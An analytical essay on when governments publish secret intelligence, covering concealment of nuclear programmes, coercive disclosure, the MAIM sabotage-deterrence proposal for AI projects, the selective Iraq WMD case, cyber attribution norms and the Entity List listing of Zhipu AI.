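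Publishing conclusions about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine worked because the world found out within weeks whether they were right. An accusation about an AI laboratory may never be tested in this way. If the United States had announced in January 2022 that a Russian data centre was designing weapons, the invasion on 24 February would not have confirmed it. A warning meant to deter can also look mistaken if it succeeds. If Russia had called off the invasion in response to the warnings, many people would have concluded that the intelligence was wrong.

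### When publicity weakens the rule

Publicising a violation can weaken the rule that was broken, even when no source is at risk. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson attribute this to two mechanisms. In the pessimism mechanism, governments that see widespread cheating expect their own cheating to do little harm to their reputations. In the threat mechanism, news of a particular violation frightens one of the violator's neighbours into breaking the rule to protect itself.

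One model of this decision involves three countries: a violator that breaks a rule, an enforcer that knows about the violation, and a bystander that doesn't know about it. If exposure will make the violator give way, the enforcer should go public, because the bystander then sees that the danger has passed. If the violator won't give way but the bystander is unlikely to copy it, the enforcer should still go public, since it risks criticism if someone later discovers that it hid the violation. The enforcer should conceal the violation only if the violator will persist and the bystander would copy it after finding out.

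Carnegie and Carson compared this with 13 secret nuclear programmes after 1967 and used declassified documents to find out what American officials believed at the time.

| | Violator likely to give way | Violator unlikely to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Others unlikely to follow | Publicised: Algeria, Libya | Publicised: Argentina, Brazil |
| Others likely to follow | Publicised: North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990 | Concealed: India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

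Israel is the clearest case of a government keeping intelligence about another country's weapon secret to slow the weapon's spread. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". American officials feared that Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries such as India, Japan and Sweden would lose interest in the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed in September to keep the weapon secret. The New York Times reported the weapon's existence the following year, but officials thought that even an imperfectly kept secret might delay other countries' weapons by five to ten years.

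American officials also expected pressure on Brazil to fail, but they didn't think Argentina would race to build a bomb in response, so they made no effort to hide Brazil's programme. The publicity unexpectedly led Brazil and Argentina to cooperate on nuclear technology, because both were so annoyed by American pressure.

All 13 cases fit the theory, which is impressive but not conclusive. Carnegie and Carson had to judge from documents how likely officials thought each outcome was, and they could have misjudged. They concede that the United States had other reasons for staying quiet about Pakistan. They also count private briefings to other governments as publicity, so the public may not have heard about intelligence they class as "publicised". Their model assumes that the enforcer cannot accuse an innocent state, because it has to present evidence. They say that relaxing this assumption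 would not change the basic results, but the model cannot help a reader judge whether an accusation is true.

For AI, the threat mechanism seems more relevant than the pessimism mechanism, which needs a rule that most states appear to follow. AI does not yet have such a rule. If a government reveals that a rival is close to a decisive military AI system, other states may well speed up their own work. Concealment also has a drawback, because once states suspect that the enforcer hides violations, they are no longer reassured when it reports none. Carnegie and Carson think that an international organisation with less freedom to choose what it reveals might help, and their 2019 work on the IAEA examines what such a body can do with secrets.

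### Disclosure as pressure

The accused state's reaction, treated so far as a drawback of releasing intelligence, can also be the purpose. In *Coercive Disclosure*, Riemer and Sobelman (2019) observed that Israel, like other states, had traditionally saved its intelligence for war but was increasingly publishing it to influence and coerce its enemies. In a later journal article, they explain that disclosure can threaten an adversary, reduce its options and force it to change its plans. It can also turn foreign governments and the public against the adversary.

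One of their cases is Israel's campaign, from 2017, against efforts by the Lebanese group Hezbollah to manufacture missiles. In September 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, showed the UN General Assembly an image of three alleged missile sites near Beirut's airport. Israel was in effect giving up its secret on purpose. A site that everyone knows about is easier to bomb and harder to use, so Hezbollah would have had to consider moving. Within days, however, the Lebanese foreign minister took foreign ambassadors on a tour of the area to show that there were no missiles. The tour couldn't establish what had been there before the accusation, but it gave Lebanon an answer to the image.

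Turkey used a different method after Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul in October 2018. It shared a transcript of its recording of the killing with other intelligence services. In December, CNN published translated excerpts, which it got from a non-Turkish source. Turkey never released the recording itself, so it could keep up the pressure on Saudi Arabia while others wondered what else the recording contained.

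Riemer and Sobelman warn that disclosure campaigns can fail or only partly succeed against an opponent that is determined or doesn't mind bad publicity. In *Official Public Intelligence Disclosure as a Tool of Foreign Policy*, Riemer concludes that disclosure can help a state deter or compel others and make its policy look legitimate if open war has not begun, but that it is no "silver bullet". In an AI dispute, disclosure would probably work best on outsiders with something to lose, such as a chip supplier or a cloud company, and less well on a military laboratory, which has fewer customers who might object.

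### Threatening to sabotage an AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which would turn this kind of pressure into a standing threat. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate all the others. Its rivals would foresee this and sabotage the project, with cyberattacks at first and missiles if necessary. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to gain sole control. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

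The paper is a forecast as well as a proposal. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney summarises it as a prediction that great powers will fear for their survival and stop their rivals by force. If that is right, states will threaten force whether or not anyone recommends it, and will have to decide what intelligence to reveal to make their threats believable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a state needs red lines that it can monitor and has clearly communicated, and a credible ability and will to act. Security at the AI projects also has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to spy on the projects and sabotage them. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), MAIM works only if the important people on each side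 already believe in it, and someone always "doesn't get the word".

A state can announce a red line without exposing its sources, but proving that it would notice a violation puts them at risk, because the rival it has to convince is the one best placed to shut them down. If it quotes a message from inside the laboratory, the laboratory will look for the leak, and if it describes malicious code it has planted in the cooling system, engineers will remove the code. Threatening a missile strike doesn't carry this risk, because everyone knows that the great powers have missiles and a large data centre can't move, so the most violent threat is also the easiest to make believable.

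The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest is meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. Satellite images cannot show whether people or machines are directing the research, so a rival would need intercepts and informants, which are the sources that would be most damaging to reveal.

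Several critics doubt that states could monitor rivals' AI programmes well enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage would stop a rival's progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* disputes the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold gives the fullest version of the objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He thinks rivals will watch chips and data centres because they are visible, and miss advances in algorithms. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which seems to have surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

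Arnold worries that the United States might attack because it sees China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, or might overlook a real breakthrough. Better spying would not necessarily reduce tensions, because an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information about its progress.

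Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but it doesn't improve visibility. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that a recursion could be over in days or weeks by saying that most projections allow months or years, which would leave time to act.

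They also argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an act of sabotage, because a state that expects its project to fail will be deterred whoever is responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that early, limited sabotage can signal to a rival that it has crossed a line. If a cooling system breaks down and nobody claims responsibility, the rival may blame the supplier or the wrong country. To send the signal, the saboteur would have to reveal itself, at least to its target.

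Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, object that threatening to sabotage another state's AI work is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for dominance, and they expect governments to have little difficulty justifying it once the danger of superintelligence is widely understood. But a general fear of superintelligence is not evidence that a particular data centre was about to produce it. To persuade other governments and the public, the saboteur would still need evidence about that project, and would still have to decide whether to expose a source by publishing it.

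Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival's behaviour could supply some of the evidence. If it rejects negotiations, refuses transparency and hardens its facilities despite repeated warnings, they say, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its intentions. This goes too far, because a company would also harden its data centres against thieves, as would any state just threatened with sabotage. Refusing transparency is somewhat better evidence, but many governments would refuse to admit a rival that had threatened to attack them.

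Their most promising answer is to use the threat of sabotage to press for inspections. States that would not accept monitoring voluntarily might prefer it to sabotage, and inspectors or devices at the data centres could then do part of the spies' work. A government could cite the inspectors' findings and keep its intercepts secret. But until the rival agrees, the threat depends on what spies can see, and Arnold's false alarms are most likely during that period.

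## How selective release misleads, and who can correct it

To judge a partial release of intelligence, a reader has to separate four practices that often occur together.

Protecting a source means leaving out names, dates or places that would show how the government learned something. Done honestly, this makes the account vaguer but not false. Omitting contrary evidence means publishing the reports that incriminate the accused state and withholding those that don't, which can give a false impression even if every published item is accurate. Overstating confidence means presenting a judgement as a fact. Fabrication means inventing evidence, though the government may not have invented it and may instead have believed a forger or a lying informant. The American and British case for invading Iraq in 2003 involved all four.

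### Three reports out of ten

Omission does more damage than it seems to. Suppose a government accuses a foreign laboratory of weapons work and has ten independent reports about it. Each report has a 60% chance of being incriminating if the accusation is true and a 30% chance if it is false, since innocent laboratories also do things that look suspicious. If at least three reports are incriminating, the government publishes three of them and doesn't mention the other seven reports.

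A reader who takes the three reports at face value gives each a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2, for a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If he initially thought the accusation was 50% likely to be true, he now puts the odds at 8 to 1 in favour, or 89%.

But he has learned only that at least three of the ten reports were incriminating. The chance of that is about 99% if the laboratory is guilty and 62% if it is innocent. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.6, so he should put the probability of guilt at 62%.

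| What the reader takes into account | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Three incriminating reports at face value | 8 | 89% |
| At least three of ten reports incriminate | 1.6 | 62% |
| Exactly three of ten reports incriminate | 0.16 | 14% |

The last row shows what would happen if the government published everything and the other seven reports were harmless. Each harmless report is evidence of innocence, and together the seven outweigh the three incriminating ones. The same three reports can therefore lead a reader to put the probability of guilt at 89% or at 14%, even though everything in them is true.

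The number of reports in the files matters as much as the quality of those published. A government with thirty reports could almost always find three that incriminate an innocent laboratory, and publishing them would prove practically nothing. Real agencies hold far more than thirty and, according to an article in Columbia Gorge News, keep reports that they later contradicted or discounted. Their files therefore almost certainly contain something to support nearly any serious allegation. A government could often say how many reports it searched without exposing a source, and readers should be suspicious if it won't.

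### When silence counts against the accuser

A stricter reader might hold the missing seven reports against the government, based on an economic theory that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out in separate papers in 1981. They considered a seller who knows how good his product is and can prove it, but can also stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, sellers with better products will speak up, which leaves only the worse ones silent. Buyers then lower their estimate, so the best of the remaining sellers speak up too. This repeats until buyers assume that any silent seller has the worst product.

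By this logic, a government with eight incriminating reports would show all eight, so one that shows three probably has only three. If a government shows none, its case looks even weaker. In the example, it must have fewer than three reports, which is about 31 times as likely if the laboratory is innocent as if it is guilty. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance of guilt should lower that estimate to 3%.

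The argument assumes that the seller could speak if he wanted to. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails when the audience can't be sure the seller has anything to disclose, because an honest seller with nothing to report then looks the same as one hiding bad news. The need for secrecy lets governments hide unfavourable reports in a similar way. Suppose that half the time, whatever the reports say, the government has to keep all of them secret to protect a source. Silence then lowers the reader's estimate only from 50% to 42%.

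Someone who can read the withheld reports in confidence could tell a real need for secrecy from an excuse. Members of the United States Congress had this access in October 2002, but very little time to use it. Rockefeller (2008), the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told the Senate in his speech *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* that senators had received the agencies' main assessment of Iraq three days before they were due to vote on war.

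### The public case against Iraq

That assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American intelligence agencies. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a later official inquiry, the agencies concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, could build a device by the end of the decade, and had biological weapons and mobile facilities.

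The CIA published an unclassified white paper on the same subject that month. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* compares it with the secret version, in which analysts wrote "We judge that all key aspects" of the biological weapons programme were active. The public version dropped "We judge that". The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* gives a similar example for chemical weapons, where "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" became a plain statement that it had. The white paper also left out the agencies' dissents.

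Removing the words "we judge" does not protect any source. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points to a draft of the white paper from July 2002, two months before Congress insisted on the estimate that the paper supposedly summarised. The paper was therefore not simply a shortened version of the estimate.

Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, presented the fullest public case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The White House's *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003) reproduces his speech and slides. Like Stevenson in 1962, he showed aerial photographs, but much of what he said depended on sources the Council could not examine.

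His main claim about biological weapons was that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for making them, on wheels and rails. According to the United Nations summary, he cited first-hand descriptions and said that within months the factories could make as much biological poison as Iraq admitted to having produced before the 1991 Gulf War. For chemical weapons, he showed a picture of the Taji munitions site. USINFO (2003), an American government news service, reported that he described four of its 15 bunkers as active, pointing to special guards and a decontamination vehicle. He said a second picture, taken as inspectors arrived in December 2002, showed two of them cleaned out. He also played a recording in which, according to PBS (2003), an Iraqi officer seemed to order the words "nerve agents" removed from radio messages.

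The nuclear case relied heavily on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Powell said they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for rockets. Powell found it odd that the tubes had to be made far more precisely than comparable American rockets required.

### Doubts inside the agencies

The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell’s U.N. Speech on Iraq* describes a memo of 31 January in which State Department analysts objected to 38 claims in a draft. Officials removed or changed 28 of them before the speech. One was that Iraqi intelligence officers were posing as weapons scientists to fool inspectors. The analysts pointed out that an impostor would have to get through interviews on nuclear physics or microbiology. The draft also had Powell say that the tubes were so unsuitable for rockets that the pressure of his hand would deform one. Engineers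 at the Department of Energy said this was wrong.

Some disputed claims stayed in Powell's speech. The analysts had warned that the supposed decontamination vehicle might be a water truck, which is common at exercises with conventional explosives. They also disagreed with the CIA about the tubes, which they called their "key remaining concern" in a second memo on 3 February, quoted in The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018). Powell told the Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, but he doubted ("I don't think so") that Iraq built its conventional weapons to a higher standard than the United States did.

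The claim about mobile factories did more harm to Powell's reputation, and the State Department's analysts hadn't objected to it. The National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents, traces this part of the speech mainly to a defector code-named Curveball, whose information had reached the CIA indirectly. A CIA representative who had met Curveball thought he had a drinking problem and was highly unreliable. Curveball's handlers didn't tell the State Department's reviewers about their doubts, so the reviewers could check whether a claim followed from the reports they had, but not whether the informant was reliable.

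Some CIA officers later said they had tried to warn the agency's leaders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, one recalled telling John McLaughlin, the deputy director, that Curveball might be a fabricator. Another described warning the director, George Tenet, by telephone around midnight before Powell's speech. Tenet apparently answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Neither man remembered being warned. McLaughlin wrote that he would never have let Powell use the material had he known, and that he and his colleagues had spent much of their time removing unreliable claims. Even if his account is right, the agency's review failed to bring the doubts about its most important informant to the people approving the speech.

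### What the inspectors reported

Two groups of UN inspectors were working in Iraq at the time. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, covered nuclear weapons. UNMOVIC, under Hans Blix, covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles.

ElBaradei had questioned the claim about the tubes before Powell made it. UN News (2003) reported in January that the tubes appeared to fit Iraq's explanation and would not be suitable for centrifuges unless modified. On 7 March, ElBaradei reported the results of a fuller investigation in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Iraq had handed over designs, purchase records and committee minutes, which showed that engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. When their copies performed badly, a series of committees changed the specifications. This explained the precision that Powell had found odd.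 The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

In his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, Blix reported that his teams had carried out more than 400 inspections and found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions. He also commented on one of Powell's cases, the trucks at a munitions depot. He said the two satellite images were taken several weeks apart and the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine, since Iraq had declared the site and would have expected a visit. In March, in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), he added that inspectors looking for the mobile factories had seen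 food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. They had also used ground-penetrating radar at several locations and found no underground weapons facilities.

None of this cleared Iraq completely. One Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for, and Blix said that they might or might not exist. Inspectors also found that Iraq's declared Al Samoud 2 missiles could exceed the permitted range of 150 kilometres, and by 7 March they had supervised the destruction of 34. Because Blix could report violations as well as the absence of evidence, he was harder to dismiss as Iraq's defender.

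Blix later explained the missing chemicals to Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010). Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991 without inviting inspectors, which was a violation, and had not recorded everything. He had assumed that the Iraqis were good bookkeepers, so he became suspicious when their figures didn't add up. American and British officials could truthfully say that Iraq had failed to account for its weapons, but this was weak evidence that it still had them.

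### The Niger documents

Reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger were part of the nuclear case. The documents behind them were forgeries, and several American officials had doubted the story early on. In October 2002 the CIA had the White House remove a reference to African uranium from a speech by President Bush because, as Tenet later told the Senate Intelligence Committee, the "reporting was weak". The State Department's analysts called the reports "highly dubious" in a dissent to the National Intelligence Estimate. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, some later intelligence reports left out this dissent.

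On 13 January 2003 one of those analysts emailed colleagues that the purchase agreement was probably a hoax. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, a companion document with the same supposed embassy stamps as the uranium papers struck him as so ridiculous that it had to be a forgery. It described a joint military campaign that included both Iraq and Iran, which had fought each other through most of the 1980s. The CIA received copies of the documents on 16 January. On 28 January Bush nevertheless told Congress that "the British government has learned" that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa (The New Yorker, 2003). Crediting Britain allowed him to make a claim that the CIA had asked him to leave out three months earlier.

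The United States gave the documents to the IAEA in February and warned that it had concerns about them. The inspectors compared their format, contents and signatures with those of real correspondence from Niger's government, and consulted outside experts. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. Democracy Now!'s *US, UK Relied on Forged Document* lists some of the errors, including names and titles that didn't match the people in office at the time. In *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger*, dated 11 March 2003, the CIA told officials that it did not dispute the finding.

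Once the inspectors had the documents themselves, they exposed the forgery easily, in a few weeks at most. If the United States had given them only a summary, they could have asked Iraq and Niger about the alleged deal but would have had no signatures to compare. The invasion began 13 days after ElBaradei announced the result.

### How often the tips led anywhere

American and British agencies also told inspectors where to look, which tested their intelligence in a way that speeches did not. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that his teams had carried out about 30 inspections based on such tips. They found some material, but nothing relevant to weapons of mass destruction. He has also put the figure at around three dozen sites, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*. The inquiry records that in February 2003 he told Tony Blair, the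 British prime minister, that only three of the sites had produced "any result at all". One tip led to a private home that held documents mainly about enriching uranium with lasers.

By its own count, Britain had passed on about 30 pieces of intelligence covering 19 sites. The Iraq Inquiry cites an earlier review by Lord Butler, which found that inspectors had visited seven of the sites, partly examined another and used ground-penetrating radar at one more. William Ehrman, a British official, told the Inquiry that inspectors had investigated about ten.

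Thirty visits is a reasonable sample. If one tip in ten had correctly located weapons, and the inspectors had recognised them on arrival, they would have had only about a 4% chance of finding none in thirty visits. The calculation assumes that the tips were independent and that Iraq hadn't moved the weapons beforehand. Blix had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where the inspectors were going.

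American officials replied that UNMOVIC had visited only 10% of the suspected sites on the CIA's list, according to the Los Angeles Times (2003). This defence is weaker than it sounds, because the agencies had either handed over their best leads first, in which case the remaining sites were probably less promising, or kept them back, which prevented the inspectors from testing them.

Blix thought London and Washington should have concluded from the visits that "their sources were poor". He said defectors who hope for a reward tend to tell interrogators what they want to hear. But he hadn't drawn the full conclusion himself at the time. He told Blair in the same conversation that he still tended to think Iraq was hiding weapons, though perhaps not many, and that he needed evidence.

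### The inquiries

After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles of the weapons Powell had described. The WMD Commission, which Bush set up in 2004, concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a research institute in Washington, pointed to an account near the end of the commission's chapter on Iraq that seems to conflict with this finding. A CIA analyst who worked in Iraq in 2003 had reported serious doubts about Curveball, but the agency was reluctant to admit the mistake because of how it would look to its own leaders and the White House.

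The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the administration's public statements with the intelligence available when officials made them. Its 2008 report, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, found that many statements matched the intelligence, which was itself wrong. Others went well beyond it, such as the claims that Iraq had a partnership with al-Qaida and weapons facilities buried too deep to bomb. Officials also left out caveats and dissenting views.

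Rockefeller thought selective declassification had made this possible. The administration could release any secret that helped its case, while anyone who released the rest to correct the picture risked prosecution. He was a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, and five of the committee's 15 members voted against the report. But anyone can compare the secret estimate with the white paper and see how they differ, whatever the motives for the changes.

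Britain's inquiry, which reported in 2016, reached a similar conclusion about the British government. According to the excerpts in Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government*, public statements had conveyed more certainty than the assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which advises British ministers. The committee had also failed to make clear to Blair that the intelligence did not prove continued weapons production "beyond reasonable doubt", and had never seriously considered that Iraq might no longer have such weapons.

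That last failure limits what fuller disclosure could have achieved. If Britain had published every assessment in full, readers would have seen more doubt about particular claims, but no analysis of the explanation that turned out to be right. An outsider might have supplied that analysis. The inquiries had access to secret files that independent experts couldn't read, but the inquiries didn't see everything either. The CIA refused to give Senate investigators its early drafts of Powell's speech. The first major inquiry report appeared in July 2004, sixteen months after the invasion.

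### Does the public believe released intelligence?

How people react to an accusation depends on what they already believe and whether they trust the accuser. In Chaudoin and Lim's model, the same accusation can persuade some people and make others less willing to believe it. It is most likely to persuade those who trust the source and don't already have a firm opinion. Believing the claim less after hearing it can be rational, because someone who thinks a government accuses innocent states more readily than guilty ones should treat its accusations as evidence of innocence (a likelihood ratio below 1).

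Governments may be able to increase support for the use of force without publishing any evidence. *Unnamed but Reassuring (2024)* reports two survey experiments with nationally representative samples on what happens when officials reveal secrets selectively, for instance by speaking to the press anonymously. It argues that such communication can raise support because people infer that the policy is succeeding. If so, a rise in support after a leak doesn't show that the public has judged the intelligence to be sound.

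Companies and private groups now own the kind of satellites that only governments once had. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) argue in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that these groups give the public another source of information, one that can confirm what a government says. In the example of the ten reports, a private analyst may not select evidence in the same way as the government. If she would have published her image whatever it showed, it deserves its full likelihood ratio, unlike the three reports chosen from ten. She is less independent if the government told her where to look or if her organisation also wants the accusation to be true.

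### What independent analysts can check

Independent analysts are best at checking things that leave a public trace. They can establish where and when a satellite took a picture and whether a building has changed since. They can ask engineers whether a technical claim makes sense. They can also compare the names in a document with the people who held office at the time, a check that would have exposed the Niger papers. Analysts sometimes find things that governments haven't announced, and Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes one such discovery.

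Outsiders can do much less with a defector's story or a recorded voice than with a photograph. When the Carnegie Endowment (2004) reviewed Powell's evidence, it identified the photographs of trucks at suspected weapons sites as apparently new material for inspectors to investigate. The case on biological weapons was harder to check because it consisted of defectors' claims and artists' drawings of laboratories that nobody had photographed. Outsiders also can't tell how many reports a government has withheld, so they can't correct for the selection even if they check every published item.

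The accused government often knows the answer but has trouble getting anyone to believe it. On 19 February 2003, Iraq's foreign minister sent the Security Council a written reply to Powell, which was circulated as an official document (Aldouri and Sabri, 2003). Iraq was right about the tubes, but its word alone was worth little because it had lied to inspectors in the 1990s about having a biological weapons programme. The IAEA could use Iraq's explanation of the tubes because it had the country's old records and could interview the engineers.

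Commercial satellite images have made outside checks easier since then. UNMOVIC was already buying them in 2003, which Blix said had not been possible in the 1990s. But governments can restrict the supply. New Space Economy's *Censorship and Commercial Earth Observation* (2026) explains that the United States licenses private imaging satellites and can interrupt or limit what a company photographs or sells ("shutter control"). Under rules from 2020, the restrictions depend partly on whether foreign companies already offer similar images, since a ban on American firms achieves little if customers can buy elsewhere.

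Officials can also simply ask companies to withhold images. *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (Kruczek, 2026) reports that on 4 April 2026, during the Iran war, the American company Planet Labs told customers it would withhold images of the Middle East indefinitely at the government's request. The airstrike on Sharif University's data centre came two days later. There can be a sound military reason to withhold such images, because they could help an enemy find troops or aim missiles. But an independent analyst would also need them to check which buildings an airstrike hit and what stood nearby.

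## Evidence behind accusations and trade restrictions on AI companies

Most government action against foreign AI work is much milder than sabotage or attack. Officials publicly accuse a company or put it on a list that cuts it off from chips, customers or investors. International law requires very little evidence for a public accusation. American law requires officials to have some evidence before they list a company, but the company may never see all of it.

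### Accusing another state

The closest thing to a norm for disclosing the evidence behind accusations comes from disputes over cyberattacks, which governments often blame on each other but seldom prove in public. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015), whose members included the United States, Russia and China, agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". The group added that tracing an attack to a state's territory or equipment may not be enough to blame that state. The General Assembly welcomed the report and called on member states to be guided by it, and a later group of experts repeated the statement in 2021.

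The word "should" makes this a recommendation. The experts also did not say what counts as substantiation or who has to receive the evidence, so a government could claim to comply by showing it privately to the accused state or to a few allies.

Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in November 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds to a cyberattack. In 2018, Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, took the same position on publishing evidence.

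China has been the most vocal opponent of accusations made without proof. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, it regularly calls them "irresponsible and unscientific", and Russia may have wanted a norm against public accusations that lack strong evidence. Both governments are frequent targets of such accusations, so demanding evidence serves their interests, as it does those of any innocent state.

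The American accusation against Russia in 2016 shows how little evidence a government could publish to support an accusation. In October, American agencies blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. On 29 December, the government released a technical report with samples of malicious code. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, a law review article, found little forensic evidence in the report to confirm the October statement.

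American prosecutors made the fuller case in July 2018, when they charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers in a detailed indictment. By then 21 months had passed, and the United States had long since expelled Russian diplomats over the affair.

### The case for a legal duty

In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr argues that states should legally require public accusations of cyberattacks to include enough evidence for others to cross-check or corroborate them, which would guard against baseless or mistaken accusations. She criticises the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for blocking the development of such standards.

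Her test would require the accuser to give outsiders evidence they can work with, but not to prove its case to a court's standard. In cyber disputes, security companies are able to use such evidence because they investigate the same attacks. In an earlier article, *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Eichensehr (2019) observes that private findings are often faster and more detailed than official ones. She would therefore keep many independent investigators even if states created an international body to attribute attacks.

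The usual objection is that evidence detailed enough to check often reveals its source. Eichensehr's rule covers only public accusations, so a government could still complain in private to protect a source. But the public would then miss some true warnings. If a similar rule had covered military plots in February 2022, the State Department could not have announced Russia's planned fake film on its spokesman's word alone.

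Outside checks may also confirm which machines were behind an intrusion without establishing who was responsible. According to *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution*, the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines, but they still struggle to establish which person, organisation or state is legally responsible.

The UN statement applies only loosely to AI. It concerns wrongful acts by states, and training a model for an army is not in itself a wrongful act. The accused is also usually a company, which cannot respond at the UN as a government would. Companies can sometimes sue, though, and lawsuits have revealed more of the evidence than any UN norm has.

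### How the Entity List works

The Entity List is the US Commerce Department's register of foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive American-controlled goods or technology. Being listed mainly threatens a Chinese AI company's supply of chips.

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. According to the Federal Register (2025), the government's official gazette, the committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote. For each addition, the government publishes the name, a short reason and the licensing policy. A listed company can apply in writing for removal.

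The voting rules make mistakes hard to undo. Suppose four agencies judge an innocent company independently, and each has a 20% chance of getting it wrong. At least three of them would vote to list it only about 2.7% of the time. If the same four later reviewed an innocent company that was already listed, all four would vote to remove it only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so it would stay listed the other 59%. Real agencies share intelligence, so their errors are not independent, and a wrongful listing is probably more likely than 2.7%.

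The regulations require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company acts against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. American courts apply the phrase "specific and articulable facts" to police stops in the street. The officer must be able to describe what he saw, rather than rely on a hunch, but he needs less evidence than he would for an arrest. By the same logic, an official who wants to list an AI laboratory must be able to point to something definite, such as a contract with a military university, but does not have to show that the accusation is more likely true than false. The standard also does not require him to make the facts public.

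Courts can rarely check whether the facts behind a trade restriction exist. Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but those claims are much harder to win.

### Zhipu AI

In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of large language models, together with nine related companies. The Federal Register notice gives the same reason for all ten, that they advance China's "military modernization through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It identifies no military customer, no project and no model. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

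The notice makes a claim about purpose but gives no evidence that a reader could check. "Integration" might mean that Zhipu installed a model in an army's command system, or only that military researchers used its published work. Officials may well have had better evidence, but the public learned only that a majority of the committee accepted the claim.

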